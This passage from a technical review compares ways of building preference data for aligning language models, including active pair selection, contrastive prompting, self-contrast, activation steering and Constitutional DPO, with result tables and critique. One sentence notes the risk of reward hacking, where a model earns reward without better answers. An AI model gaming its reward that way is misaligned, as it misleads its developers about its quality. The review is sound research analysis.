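Oh and colleagues attribute the overall result to the quality of the candidates, arguing that a modern model's own answers are already varied and relevant, so two random ones make a useful pair. The selection rule, the only one the study tested, may also explain the result. At the start of training, the policy and the reference model are identical, so every implicit-reward gap is zero and the second stage has no basis for choosing between pairs. Later, it selects pairs that the policy already orders with confidence, for which the DPO update is small unless the judge disagrees with that order.

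One cycle of choosing pairs and training on them also took much longer, at 181 seconds compared with 9 seconds when pairs were chosen at random. At an assumed price of 3 dollars per GPU-hour, the extra time costs about 14 cents, far less than a few minutes of a specialist's labelling. If the judge is automatic, that money might be better spent on more labels.

### When a few comparisons are much harder

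Selection should help most when some comparisons need many more labels than others. Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, formalise this idea for a learner that tries to predict the preferred answer in every pair. Their simpler algorithm scores each pair by

(half-width of the confidence interval for the reward difference) − |estimated reward difference|

The score is positive only if the interval includes zero, which means that the order of the two answers is still uncertain. In the four-answer example, half the range of the three estimated differences can serve as a rough half-width. The pair C and D then has the widest interval, with a half-width of 2.0, but C is ahead in all three estimates and the score is −0.5. The pair B and C has a half-width of 1.65 and a score of 1.25, so Zhao and Jun's rule would select it.

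They prove the advantage in a case with d unrelated comparisons. All but one have a reward difference of 1, and the last has a small difference ε. A rule based only on the width of the interval keeps selecting every comparison and needs about d/ε² labels. Their rule stops selecting the easy ones and needs about d + 1/ε². With d = 100 and ε = 0.1, these come to 10,000 and 200, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. If every comparison had a difference of ε, both rules would need about d/ε² labels.

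This result is a limited guide to alignment. A pair with a small reward difference is hard to order, but choosing the worse answer loses little reward. At a reward difference of ε = 0.1, a judge prefers the better answer only 52.5 per cent of the time, so the learner needs many independent labels to order the pair, which an AI judge cannot provide if it gives the same verdict every time.

Zhao and Jun tested the rule on Anthropic's human-labelled helpfulness and harmlessness data, averaging results over 50 runs. They kept a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model frozen and trained only a linear reward function on top of it. The reward function predicted held-out preferences better when their rule selected the training data than when the data was selected at random or by four other methods. A method that picked only the smallest estimated gaps did poorly at first and caught up later.

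The resulting reward functions were also better at picking the best of eight answers, although some confidence intervals included zero. Zhao and Jun did not train a language model on the selected pairs, and they leave open how much a more accurate reward model improves alignment.

### Weak models and difficult tasks

Xu and colleagues compared selection rules on reasoning problems, judging answers by whether they were correct. In each of four rounds, GPT-5 labelled 300 pairs and could see the reference solutions. The table gives final accuracy in per cent. The three middle columns show results for earlier selection rules, and CoAct is the researchers' own method.

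| Model and task | Before training | Random | Entropy | Preference certainty | Both | CoAct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B, GSM8K | 23.53 | 34.57 | 36.56 | 37.28 | 39.41 | 43.58 |
| Llama3-8B, MATH | 4.62 | 12.07 | 12.94 | 11.08 | 13.07 | 14.46 |
| Llama3-8B, WebInstruct | 7.69 | 9.62 | 10.11 | 14.53 | 14.87 | 15.97 |
| Qwen3-4B, GSM8K | 88.39 | 93.57 | 94.02 | 94.03 | 94.58 | 94.84 |
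| Qwen3-4B, MATH | 69.17 | 70.89 | 70.14 | 70.52 | 70.21 | 75.71 |
| Qwen3-4B, WebInstruct | 35.92 | 44.12 | 47.83 | 51.25 | 52.48 | 53.96 |

The earlier rules beat random choice in 14 of 18 comparisons, a much larger share than in Oh and colleagues' experiments. On GSM8K, the best and worst methods differed by 9.01 points for Llama3-8B but only 1.27 for Qwen3-4B. Xu and colleagues conclude that selection matters less for stronger models.

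Room for improvement on the task may explain this better than the strength of the model. Qwen3-4B already solved 88 per cent of the GSM8K problems, so no method could gain much. It started at only 36 per cent on WebInstruct, a set of physics problems, and the methods differed there by 9.84 points, more than the 6.35 for the weaker Llama3-8B.

Choosing what to label accounts for only part of CoAct's lead. CoAct samples eight answers to each problem and measures how many reach the same final result. It takes the chosen answer from those with the most common result and the rejected answer from those with the rarest. GPT-5 checks the low-agreement pairs and the high-agreement pairs whose problems differ most from those the model has solved correctly. CoAct also trains on the remaining high-agreement pairs without checking them, and generates new problems.

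Without the unchecked pairs and the new problems, CoAct scored 36.38 on GSM8K with Llama3-8B, 1.81 points above random choice but below all three earlier rules. On MATH, this reduced version scored 11.95, slightly below random choice.

The unchecked pairs can help even if many have wrong labels. Xu and colleagues prove that adding N_ai such pairs to N_o correct ones reduces the policy's shortfall by a factor of at least

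√(1 + N_ai(1 − 2e)² / N_o)

where e is the share of wrong labels. With 300 correct pairs and 3,000 unchecked ones, the factor is about 2.1 at an error rate of 20 per cent, but only 1.05 at 45 per cent.

The proof assumes that errors are random, but a model can repeat the same mistake in all eight answers. In the last round on GSM8K, 83 per cent of the high-agreement pairs that CoAct sent to GPT-5 were in the wrong order. Agreement among a model's own answers is therefore a poor test of correctness on unfamiliar problems.

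### Why the findings differ

The more plausible explanations for the disagreement are differences in the scoring rule, the way the label trains the model, and the noise in the judge. The strength of the starting model does not fully explain it, because Asghari and colleagues trained a larger model than any in Oh and colleagues' study, yet reported much larger gains. The richness of the candidate pool does not fully explain it either, since both groups chose from the model's own answers.

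Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) provide evidence on the first two in *ActiveUltraFeedback*. They collected answers to each UltraFeedback prompt from 30 models, used an ensemble to choose one pair, and had a large language model judge it. They used the same pairs to train an 8-billion-parameter model with DPO and, separately, a reward model. The table gives the DPO model's improvement over the starting model in average score on four benchmarks, and the reward model's improvement over its untrained version on RewardBench 2. Both scores run from 0 to 1.

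| Selection rule | DPO | Reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Random | +0.046 | +0.278 |
| Greatest disagreement | +0.016 | +0.297 |
| Double Thompson sampling | +0.023 | +0.224 |
| Largest plausible gap in reward | +0.120 | +0.339 |

Choosing pairs by disagreement did worse than choosing them at random for DPO, but about as well for the reward model, where Melikidze and colleagues treat differences below 0.02 as noise. A reward model can apply what it learns from an uncertain comparison to later answers, whereas DPO trains the policy directly on the two answers in the pair. This may explain why choosing by disagreement worked for Asghari and colleagues, but the explanation is incomplete because the method did not clearly beat random choice for reward models either.

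Large predicted gaps worked very well in the last row, which complicates the criticism of Oh and colleagues' rule. But Melikidze and colleagues predicted the gap with a separate ensemble and chose among answers from strong and weak models, so a large gap usually reflected a real difference in quality. Oh and colleagues instead used the policy's own implicit reward on answers from a single model.

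The judges also made different kinds of errors. The simulated labels in *Efficient Exploration at Scale* contained the kind of random noise that the Bradley-Terry model assumes, which averages out with more labels. A weak reward model like DeBERTa makes systematic errors instead. Selecting uncertain pairs may increase the share of wrong labels, because pairs that are hard for the learner to compare may also be hard for the judge. CoAct avoided much of this problem by giving GPT-5 the reference solutions.

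None of these studies varied the scoring rule, training method and judge separately while keeping the model and prompts fixed. An informative test would run Asghari and colleagues' ensemble rule in online DPO with the GPT-5 judges, and Oh and colleagues' rule with a separate reward model. Of these experiments, only Zhao and Jun's used labels directly from people, and theirs did not train a language model. It therefore remains untested whether selection reduces the number of human labels needed to align a model, even though the expense of those labels is the main reason to use it.

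## Rejected answers from opposed prompts and from the model's own samples

The methods described so far all need a judge to compare answers. A developer can avoid most of this labelling by generating pairs of answers in a way that suggests which one is better. The developer can give the model opposed prompts, one asking for good behaviour and one for bad, or pair the model's ordinary samples, as rejected answers, with answers the developer already trusts. Both methods assume that the synthetic negative is the worse answer.

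### Labels that follow from the prompt

Yang, Klein and colleagues (July 2023) introduced contrastive prompting as a source of preference pairs in *RLCD*, short for reinforcement learning from contrastive distillation. For each conversation, they wrote two prompts that differed only in a short bracketed description beside the assistant's name, which contained the word "harmless" in the first prompt and "harmful" in the second. They labeled the answer to the first prompt as chosen and the answer to the second as rejected, without further checks. They then trained a preference model on these pairs and used it as the reward in reinforcement learning.

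Yang and colleagues give two rules for writing the prompts. First, the positive prompt should be more likely than the negative one to produce the desired trait, so that the answers differ as much as possible in that trait. Second, the two prompts should otherwise be worded as similarly as possible, so that the answers differ little in anything else. They advise developers to focus on the second rule, because a small change of wording already produced a strong contrast.

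The main alternative to contrastive prompting was reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), used in the comparison stage of Constitutional AI, where a model judges two ordinary samples. These samples are often equally good or equally bad. In one example, a user wanted to insult someone publicly, and both of LLaMA-7B's ordinary answers helped, yet the judge gave them probabilities of 0.42 and 0.58 of being better. The opposed prompts produced one answer that warned against the idea and another that encouraged it. Contrastive prompting reduces labelling errors but loses close comparisons, which are useful when the labels are accurate.

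Opposed prompts can label pairs more accurately than a judge if the judge's errors are large enough. Suppose the quality of a model's answers is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and the opposed prompts raise or lower the average by 0.5. The chosen answer is then better about 76 per cent of the time. A judge comparing two ordinary samples picks the better one about 70 per cent of the time if its error in estimating their difference in quality has a standard deviation of 2, and about 80 per cent of the time if the standard deviation is 1.

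The experiments fit this pattern. Yang and colleagues trained LLaMA-7B in every experiment, but generated the preference data with either LLaMA-7B or LLaMA-30B. They also tested a version that kept the RLCD answers but had the model relabel them as in RLAIF. The table shows the percentage of comparisons in which GPT-4 preferred the RLCD model.

| Compared with | Data from | Harmlessness | Helpfulness on harmful prompts | Helpfulness | Story outlines |
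|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLAIF | 7B | 84.8 | 71.0 | 85.4 | 78.5 |
| RLAIF | 30B | 60.3 | 55.3 | 47.8 | 35.9 |
| RLCD answers, relabelled | 7B | 86.0 | 75.8 | 86.3 | 88.8 |
| RLCD answers, relabelled | 30B | 54.6 | 53.2 | 47.3 | 36.4 |

At 7B, relabelling the same answers removed RLCD's advantage, so the smaller model was much better at producing contrasting answers than at judging which was better. At 30B, the two kinds of label were about equally useful. Human raters also clearly preferred RLCD to RLAIF at 7B, but at 30B the average scores differed by at most about half a point on an eight-point scale.

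RLCD's preference model agreed with human harmlessness labels only 52.4 per cent of the time when trained on data from a 7B model, and 55.9 per cent with data from a 30B model. RLAIF's preference model did worse than chance, at 35.6 and 45.7 per cent. Yang and colleagues did not test DPO or train a model larger than 7B.

Later work kept the opposed prompts but changed their instructions or how they shaped the answers. Constitutional DPO, for example, prompts a model to write an answer that breaks a stated principle.

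### Checking pairs against both prompts

Sampling is random, so the positive prompt sometimes produces the worse answer. Liu, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Large Language Model Alignment Through Self-Rewarding Contrastive Prompt Distillation*, therefore score each pair with the same two prompts that produced it:

R = log[π(a₁ | p₊, x) / π(a₁ | p₋, x)] − log[π(a₂ | p₊, x) / π(a₂ | p₋, x)]

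Here a₁ comes from the positive prompt p₊ and a₂ from the negative prompt p₋. If a₁ is 20 times as likely under the positive prompt as under the negative one, and a₂ is 5 times as likely under the negative prompt, R is log 100, or about 4.6. This means the model is 100 times as likely to produce the two answers from these prompts as it is with the prompts swapped.

The score therefore measures how clearly the answers can be matched to their prompts, and only indirectly measures quality. On a set of safety prompts, GPT-4 preferred the positive-prompt answer in only 35 per cent of pairs with scores between 0 and 10, though the rest may include ties. It preferred that answer in 80 per cent of pairs with scores above 30. Even a score of 5 means odds of about 150 to 1 in favour of the correct match between prompts and answers, so a model can follow both prompts recognisably without making the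 positive-prompt answer better.

The score was still much more accurate than asking a small model to judge the answers in words. On pairs that Llama2-7B had generated, the score agreed with GPT-4 77.4 per cent of the time, compared with 55.5 per cent for Llama2-7B's verbal judgments and 64.9 per cent for those of the much larger Llama2-70B. On answers from an existing dataset, the score's agreement fell to 53.8 per cent, which makes sense if it mainly reflects which prompt the model was following.

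Liu, Bai and colleagues also put the score into the DPO loss, which becomes

−log σ(margin − β₁ · R)

where the margin is the difference in implicit reward, β₁ sets the weight of the score, and upper and lower limits on R prevent extreme values. A high score makes training push for a larger margin. A negative score weakens the push but does not reverse it, so a pair in the wrong order still teaches the model the wrong preference.

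In tests with Llama2-7B, the full method won 30 per cent of comparisons with a version that left out the score used to check the labels, and lost 17 per cent. It won 53 per cent and lost 24 per cent against a version that sampled both answers from the same prompt. The opposed prompts therefore contributed more than the score.

### More kinds of contrast

Pairs made from a fixed set of opposed phrases all contain much the same contrast. *PopAlign* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, October 2024) adds variety by producing six pairs for each instruction, each pair by a different method. Wang and colleagues checked 200 samples of the training data to see how often GPT-4 and PairRM, the small ranking model used in the SELM experiments, preferred the supposedly better answer. The last two columns give these percentages.

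| Contrast | Source of the chosen answer | Source of the rejected answer | GPT-4 | PairRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefix | Positive phrase, as in RLCD | Negative phrase | 75.5 | 56.5 |
| Demonstration | Prompt with examples of good answers | Prompt with examples of bad answers | 76.5 | 65.5 |
| Elicitive | Model first thinks about how to answer well | Model first thinks about how to answer badly | 91.5 | 85.5 |
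| Model size | Yi-34B-Chat | Yi-6B-Chat | 88.0 | 73.0 |
| Leaderboard | Yi-34B-Chat | Vicuna-33B, a lower-ranked model | 84.0 | 65.5 |
| Refinement | Second attempt, after a request to improve | First attempt | 55.5 | 50.5 |

The elicitive contrast probably works best because the model can set the criteria for a good or bad answer to each instruction. Refinement performed close to chance, and when GPT-4 rated the first attempt higher, the second was often too long and detailed. On average across the six methods, GPT-4's judgments differed from about one label in five.

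Wang, Wang and colleagues trained Yi-6B-Chat with DPO, using UltraFeedback instructions. They compared PopAlign with RLAIF, RLCD, context distillation, and DPO on UltraFeedback's original labels. Context distillation fine-tunes the model on the positive-prompt answers. The harmlessness and helpfulness columns in the table give each model's win rate against PopAlign, so 50 means a tie. The last two columns give ordinary benchmark win rates.

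| Training | Harmlessness | Helpfulness | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (Yi-6B-Chat) | 48.4 | 36.0 | 11.8 | 4.1 |
| UltraFeedback labels | 50.9 | 50.2 | 15.8 | 5.7 |
| RLAIF | 49.5 | 34.5 | 11.7 | 4.5 |
| Context distillation | 43.4 | 31.9 | 10.3 | 5.7 |
| RLCD | 35.9 | 47.2 | 16.9 | 3.9 |
| PopAlign | 50.0 | 50.0 | 19.0 | 5.5 |

PopAlign improved helpfulness considerably but had almost no effect on harmlessness. In harmlessness comparisons against PopAlign, RLCD did much worse than the untrained model, which suggests that opposed phrases can damage a model that already behaves well. The comparison with RLCD doesn't isolate the effect of variety, because PopAlign makes six pairs per instruction and RLCD makes one, so some of PopAlign's advantage may come from having more data.

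The ablation, which trained models on each contrast separately, provides better evidence for variety. Models trained on the elicitive contrast scored highest on helpfulness and those trained on the leaderboard contrast scored highest on harmlessness, each beating the full mixture on that measure. The mixture scored highest on Arena-Hard and MT-Bench. When the researchers added the contrasts one after another, demonstrations improved helpfulness but reduced harmlessness. Refinement did little alone but helped when added last, despite its unreliable labels.

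### Steering the model while it writes

Another way to produce a contrast is to change the model's internal state. *Icon2* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, EMNLP 2025) uses opposed prompts only to find a direction in the model's representations, the lists of numbers that each layer computes for each token.

They began with four criteria: honesty, harmlessness, helpfulness and a general standard of good answers. For each one, they ran 1,024 instructions through the model twice, once with a positive system prompt and once with a negative one, and recorded the representation of the last token at every layer. They subtracted the negative representations from the positive ones and used principal component analysis to find the direction in which these differences varied most. This gave one direction, u, for each layer and criterion.

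Chen and colleagues also used the model to generate instructions. They gave it only the part of its chat template that comes before a user's message, and it filled in the message. They collected a million instructions this way and scored each by how strongly its representations pointed along the directions, averaged over the layers. They then kept 100,000 high-scoring instructions and recorded the best-matching criterion for each.

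While the model writes each token of an answer, the method changes its representation z to

z + γ · u

at layers 10 to 20. They used γ = 0.1 for the chosen answer and −0.05 for the rejected one. Both answers respond to the same text, so neither prompt asks for bad behaviour, and two passes through the model produce a finished pair.

Chen and colleagues report average gains of 13.89 percentage points on AlpacaEval 2.0 and 13.45 on Arena-Hard for Llama3-8B and Qwen2-7B, compared with models that had received only supervised fine-tuning. On AlpacaEval, the length-corrected win rate rose from 5.59 to 23.22 per cent for Llama and from 9.95 to 20.00 per cent for Qwen. Those two gains average 13.84 points, slightly less than the reported 13.89, because the paper's text lists the Qwen gain as 10.15, although the figures in its table give 10.05.

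The new method's advantage over other ways of making preference data is much smaller. The strongest alternative on these benchmarks, which had the model refine one of its own samples, scored 18.38 per cent for Llama and 17.39 per cent for Qwen on AlpacaEval. The new method beat it by an average of 3.7 points on AlpacaEval and 1.5 points on Arena-Hard.

Much of the improvement also came from the instructions. In a smaller test with 20,000 randomly chosen instructions per set, steering scored 12.8 with instructions from UltraFeedback and 17.1 with instructions from the model. With the same instructions, steering beat sampling five answers and ranking them with a reward model by only 0.8 to 2.9 points. The reported 48.1 per cent cost saving is relative to a method in which the model judges its own samples. Compared with refinement, the saving was about 29 per cent.

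Chen and colleagues reject the direct use of opposed system prompts because it gives little control and risks reward hacking, where a model learns to earn reward without giving better answers. But their steering directions also come from such prompts, so any consistent difference in the prompts' wording or tone can carry over. Increasing γ did not always help, because it added noise to the answers.

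### Trusted answers against the model's own samples

Many developers already have good answers in their supervised fine-tuning data. *Extensive Self-Contrast Enables Feedback-Free Language Model Alignment* (Liu, Song and colleagues, 2024) uses these as the chosen answers and samples the rejected ones from the fine-tuned model. The main danger is a false negative, a rejected sample that is at least as good as the chosen answer.

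Self-Contrast, released in March 2024, tries to remove false negatives with an embedding model, which turns each text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings have similar lists. For each prompt, the researchers sampled 32 answers and measured the cosine similarity of each to the trusted answer. On two general datasets, they discarded the most similar 75 per cent, which left eight negatives. To get 16, they sampled 64 answers. They then trained with DPO on pairs of the trusted answer and each remaining negative.

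Their argument for using many negatives is that good answers tend to be alike, while bad ones fail in many ways. There is one correct result to an arithmetic problem, for instance, but there are countless wrong ones. They model the contributions of chosen and rejected answers to the DPO gradient as random quantities with standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂ and correlation ρ, and define

λ = σ₂² / (σ₁² + σ₂² − 2ρσ₁σ₂)

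If l is less than 1/(1 − λ), one chosen answer with m negatives estimates the gradient at least as accurately as l independent pairs when

m ≥ λ / (λ + 1/l − 1)

Suppose rejected answers have three times the standard deviation of chosen ones and ρ = 0, so λ = 0.9. Nine negatives are then worth five independent pairs and 16 are worth about 6.4, with a ceiling of 10 pairs however many negatives are added. If both kinds of answer vary equally, the ceiling is two pairs. The formula assumes every negative is valid and measures only random error. Extra samples do not correct the systematic error from false negatives.

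The table shows results for Mistral-7B. The first two columns give MT-Bench scores after training on two general datasets, UltraChat and Nectar. The last column gives the percentage win rate, judged by a reward model, against the trusted answers in Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data.

| Training | UltraChat | Nectar | Anthropic data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 5.90 | 6.78 | 40.02 |
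| DPO on labelled pairs | 6.64 | 7.22 | 80.74 |
| One unfiltered sample | 6.55 | 7.06 | 78.53 |
| One filtered negative | 6.75 | 7.28 | 82.26 |
| 8 filtered negatives | 6.88 | 7.39 | 83.72 |
| 16 filtered negatives | 6.87 | 7.41 | 85.45 |

Most of the improvement came from the first negative. Increasing the number from one to 16 added 0.12 and 0.13 points on MT-Bench, and the step from eight to 16 added almost nothing. This levelling-off is consistent with the ceiling in the theorem. However, using 16 negatives also gives the model 16 times as many training pairs, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of variety from that of extra training.

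Keeping a smaller share of the least similar samples left fewer false negatives, according to a reward model, but beyond a certain point the trained model got worse. The remaining samples were often irrelevant or obviously bad. Similarity to one trusted answer is also a crude measure of quality. The filter may discard a solution that copies the trusted wording but gets the final number wrong, even though the model needs to learn to correct that mistake. It may also keep a good solution that uses another method, which creates a false negative.

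### Improved answers against early drafts

Self-Contrast needs a trusted answer for every prompt. SynPO, the method in *Self-Boosting Large Language Models with Synthetic Preference Data* (Dong, Dong and colleagues, 2025), needs only a small set of trusted answers, from which it learns to improve the model's drafts on new prompts. The set contains GPT-4 Turbo's answers to 18,000 UltraFeedback prompts.

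Before the loop begins, the researchers train a copy of the model to write prompts from three keywords. They then take keywords from web pages to generate 50,000 new prompts per round. Each round has four further steps:

1. The current model answers the 18,000 original prompts. A fresh copy of the initial model learns to turn these answers into the GPT-4 Turbo ones, and becomes the improver.
2. The current model drafts answers to the new prompts, and the improver rewrites them. The rewritten answers are the candidates for the chosen role.
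3. The rejected answers come from the initial model. A scoring model keeps only the pairs with a large difference in quality.
4. The new pairs join those from earlier rounds, and the initial model trains on all of them to become the next current model.

The draft and the rejected answer come from the same model only in the first round. In later rounds, the improver starts from better drafts while the rejected answers stay at the initial level, which maintains the quality gap between the improved and rejected answers. The last step uses SimPO, a variant of DPO that needs no reference model and divides each answer's log-probability by its length.

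| Round | Mistral-7B, AlpacaEval 2.0 | Mistral-7B, Arena-Hard | Llama3-8B, AlpacaEval 2.0 | Llama3-8B, Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 6.6 | 2.0 | 5.4 | 2.7 |
| 1 | 13.3 | 9.8 | 10.6 | 11.6 |
| 2 | 25.7 | 20.8 | 23.4 | 24.6 |
| 3 | 31.7 | 24.1 | 28.6 | 32.5 |
| 4 | 34.0 | 22.8 | 32.1 | 31.4 |

These win rates kept rising on AlpacaEval but peaked in the third round on Arena-Hard. After four rounds of a method in which the model judges its own samples, the AlpacaEval win rate was 26.1 per cent for Mistral and 24.8 per cent for Llama. Mistral's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 34.72 to 31.08 per cent, while Llama's rose from 51.93 to 55.72 per cent. Dong and colleagues attribute this difference to the scoring models used to filter the pairs, which were PairRM for Mistral and a much larger reward model for Llama.

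GPT-4 Turbo's answers account for a large part of the result. Fine-tuning Llama directly on the 18,000 answers raised its AlpacaEval score from 5.4 to 20.1, more than half of SynPO's total gain. AlpacaEval also uses GPT-4 Turbo as both judge and opponent, so adopting GPT-4 Turbo's style may raise a model's score. The "self-boosting" in the title therefore describes how the data grow, but the quality standard for those data comes from a stronger model.

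### When the assumed order fails

False negatives become more common as training succeeds. If the model's samples become as good as the trusted answers, about half the pairs will be in the wrong order. DPO gives these pairs the most weight when the policy ranks them correctly, so it strongly trains the policy away from that correct preference. If the implicit rewards differ by 2, the weight is 0.88, compared with 0.12 for a pair whose label agrees with the policy.

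SynPO reduces this risk by taking rejected answers from the initial model and filtering the pairs, but the filtering requires a judge, which synthetic labels were supposed to replace.

Opposed prompts and steering fail in a different way when the model cannot produce the contrast. A weak model may be unable to write a more helpful answer, so both answers are equally poor. A model with thorough safety training may refuse both the harmless and the harmful version of a request. The pair is then labeled even though its answers don't differ in the relevant way, and sampling more pairs from the same prompts won't help.

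Pairs can also differ mainly in style. If every chosen answer comes from a different model than the rejected ones, training can reduce the loss by learning to recognise that model's style. In a likely example, Dong and colleagues paired GPT-4 Turbo's answers with the initial Llama model's drafts. The trained model scored 11.6 on AlpacaEval, compared with 20.1 after fine-tuning alone on the same answers. When they fine-tuned the model first and then paired the same answers with its new drafts, the score rose to 24.6, probably because the chosen and rejected answers had become more alike in style.

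RLCD's second rule addresses this problem by keeping the prompts almost identical, but it doesn't control the answers. The answer that encouraged the insult began "By all means", and if many rejected answers begin that way, a model can tell them from the chosen ones by the first three words. A developer can check for this by testing how well length or opening words alone predict which answer was rejected.

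## Rejected answers written to break a principle

Answers to opposed prompts can differ in many ways besides the intended one. A developer can control the difference better by taking a good text and rewriting it to break one stated principle. The original becomes the chosen answer and the rewritten version the rejected one. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024) introduced this method as Constitutional DPO in *Weaver*, a report on a family of writing models from the company AIWaves.

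### How Constitutional DPO makes a pair

Wang, Chen and colleagues argue that language models are poor literary critics, so an AI judge's labels for creative writing contain many errors. Their procedure avoids such labels in four steps:

1. Professional writers and editors write principles for each kind of writing task. With each principle, they supply one text that follows it, one that breaks it, and the reasons why.
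2. The researchers take the highest-scoring examples from their instruction data. Each one combines a human-written text with an instruction that GPT-4 wrote to fit it.
3. A GPT model reads the principles for the task and picks the one that best explains why the text is good.
4. The model rewrites the text to break that principle while changing as little else as possible.

The experts wrote more than 200 principles, and the procedure produced 25,000 pairs, an average of at most about 125 per principle. The researchers trained their models on these pairs with ordinary DPO at β = 0.1.

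Wang, Chen and colleagues report 25,000 pairs, which doesn't match their description of the data. They took 500 texts from each subdomain and made one rejected version of each text. The 34 subdomains they list would give only 17,000 pairs, and reaching 25,000 would require 50. They may have divided the subdomains more finely for this step, but they don't explain the difference.

They also treat the human texts as samples from the best policy, which is a strong assumption. Many of the texts were popular posts, articles and stories that the researchers selected by likes, upvotes or number of readers. The automatic score used to rank the examples measured the quality of the instruction and its relevance to the text, but not the quality of the writing.

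Human-written texts can improve coverage if the model would rarely write anything similar. But the chosen texts came from the top of the same ranked pool as the fine-tuning data, so the models had probably trained on them already. If so, most of the new information in these pairs came from the rejected versions.

### A pair about narrative perspective

One of the principles for fiction requires the narrative perspective to stay consistent with the outline or the earlier text. Suppose a prompt asks for the next lines of a story that its main character, Anna, has narrated so far. A pair might look like this:

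- **Chosen:** I opened the stove. The letters were gone, and my hands came out black with soot.
- **Rejected:** Anna opened the stove. The letters were gone, and her hands came out black with soot.

Only two of the 16 words differ, so they can account for most of the margin in the DPO loss. If training raises the probability of opening with "I" from 0.50 to 0.60 and lowers the probability of opening with "Anna" from 0.10 to 0.05, the first word adds 0.1 × (log 1.2 + log 2), or about 0.09, to the margin. The pair gives a precise signal about narration, but training on such similar texts can also make both less likely.

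From this pair, a model could learn to keep the perspective consistent or just to prefer first-person stories. To prevent the latter, the dataset also needs stories with an outside narrator, in which the rejected version switches to "I". The description of Constitutional DPO doesn't mention such balancing.

### The evidence from Weaver

The researchers tested Weaver on more than 1,000 Chinese writing instructions, with GPT-4 scoring the answers out of 10. The largest Weaver model, with 34 billion parameters, averaged 8.54, compared with 8.32 for GLM-4 and 8.19 for GPT-4. It scored much higher than both for creativity, but lower for relevance to the instruction.

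In a separate test, 44 professional writers and editors made 3,540 comparisons between models. Weaver's Elo rating, a score calculated from wins and losses, was 1576, and GPT-4's was 1501. The 75-point gap means Weaver would win about 61 per cent of comparisons with GPT-4.

Neither result shows how much of Weaver's advantage, if any, came from Constitutional DPO. Before that step, the models had already been further pretrained on selected books, stories and articles, then fine-tuned on 400,000 examples. The evaluation compares the finished models with other developers' models and includes no Weaver model trained without the preference step or with ordinary AI-labelled pairs instead.

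The report also gives inconsistent results for a user study with five writers. Its introduction says Weaver made them 47 per cent more productive than GPT-4 did, while its evaluation section reports an efficiency gain of about three times.

Wang, Chen and colleagues claim that their pairs contain less noise than those from an AI judge or from RLCD's opposed prompts. This is plausible, since damaging a good text is usually easier than judging two unfamiliar ones. But they do not report how often the rewritten text was worse, or how often the rewriting damaged it in ways unrelated to the chosen principle.

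### Checking that only the intended fault appears

Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) add this kind of check in *On Predicting the Post-training Potential of Pre-trained LLMs*. They use the pairs to test models that have only been pretrained, and estimate how well those models will perform after further training. They do not train on the pairs, but their procedure could also produce training data.

Each prompt comes with a list of criteria, such as including a safety warning or following a required format. Gemini 3 Pro writes an answer, and GPT-4.1 checks it against every criterion. If the answer fails any of them, Gemini receives an explanation and tries again until its answer passes them all.

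Gemini then writes a worse version of about the same length that breaks a selected set of criteria. GPT-4.1 checks that this version breaks every selected criterion and still satisfies all the others. If the version fails either check, Gemini revises it again. For the story about Anna, the second check should catch a rewrite that changes the narrator but also spoils the plot.

The method brings back an AI judge, but the judge only has to decide whether an answer meets each named criterion, which is easier than ranking two answers. Errors still accumulate when the list of criteria is long. A judge that was right 98 per cent of the time on each of 12 criteria, with independent errors, would get all 12 right only about 78 per cent of the time.

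The researchers produced 28,683 pairs and asked people to review 100 of them. The reviewers agreed with the automatic labels 92 per cent of the time, which suggests the checks work well, though with such a small sample the true rate could be several points higher or lower.

On a benchmark of complex instructions, DeepSeek-V3.1 identified the better answer in 93.1 per cent of pairs with five broken criteria, but in only 70.1 per cent of pairs with one. Pairs in which the rejected answer breaks one principle, as in Constitutional DPO, are therefore likely to be among the harder ones for a model to order. They could be more informative than pairs with obvious faults if they are labelled correctly.

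### Keeping rejected answers close to the model's own

A rejected answer may contain a verified fault that the model being trained would never commit. Constitutional DPO is especially prone to this problem because a person wrote the chosen text and another model wrote the rejected one. *Self-Steering Optimization* (Xiang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) tries to make pairs that are correctly ordered and close to the model's usual output.

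A separate model writes a good and a bad principle for each prompt. For a prompt requesting three similes in ascending order, the good principle is to identify a common characteristic and explain the order, and the bad principle is to ignore the task and give a vague, unrelated answer. A capable model would rarely answer that way without being told to.

The method first trains a copy of the model to generate better pairs. For each prompt, the original model gives an answer y⁺ under the good principle, y⁻ under the bad principle and y° under neither. With x⁺ and x⁻ for the prompts that include the good and bad principles, the copy learns from two preferences:

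- for x⁺, it should prefer y⁺ to y⁻
- for x⁻, it should prefer y° to y⁺

In each case, a small additional term directly raises the probability of the preferred answer. The second preference is unusual because it teaches the copy to respond to a bad principle with an ordinary answer. The trained copy then generates the chosen and rejected answers used to train the original model with DPO.

This makes the rejected answers more realistic, but they may break the stated principle less clearly. The order of a pair then depends more on whether following the good principle improves on the model's ordinary answer. In this respect, the method resembles Self-Contrast, which uses ordinary samples as rejected answers.

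The table gives length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0 as percentages. "Principles" means pairs generated from the good and bad principles without the trained copy, and "steering" means the full method. IPO is a variant of DPO that aims for a fixed margin between the answers. Before this training, all four models scored between 19.5 and 20.6.

| Starting model | DPO, UltraFeedback | DPO, principles | DPO, steering | IPO, UltraFeedback | IPO, principles | IPO, steering |
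|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, fine-tuned only | 22.0 | 29.5 | 35.0 | 48.1 | 47.9 | 51.4 |
| Qwen2, fine-tuned only | 20.2 | 37.7 | 43.0 | 43.9 | 44.8 | 46.2 |
| Llama 3, already aligned | 23.8 | 23.8 | 25.6 | 32.1 | 30.1 | 32.4 |
| Qwen2, already aligned | 20.4 | 34.7 | 36.5 | 30.9 | 27.8 | 28.4 |

Steering improved on the plain principles in all eight cases, by 0.6 to 5.5 points. The comparison with UltraFeedback is much less stable. With DPO, UltraFeedback's labels added little, but changing the loss to IPO raised the first Llama model's score from 22.0 to 48.1 on the same data. The large advantage of synthetic pairs under DPO is therefore weak evidence about the general quality of the two datasets.

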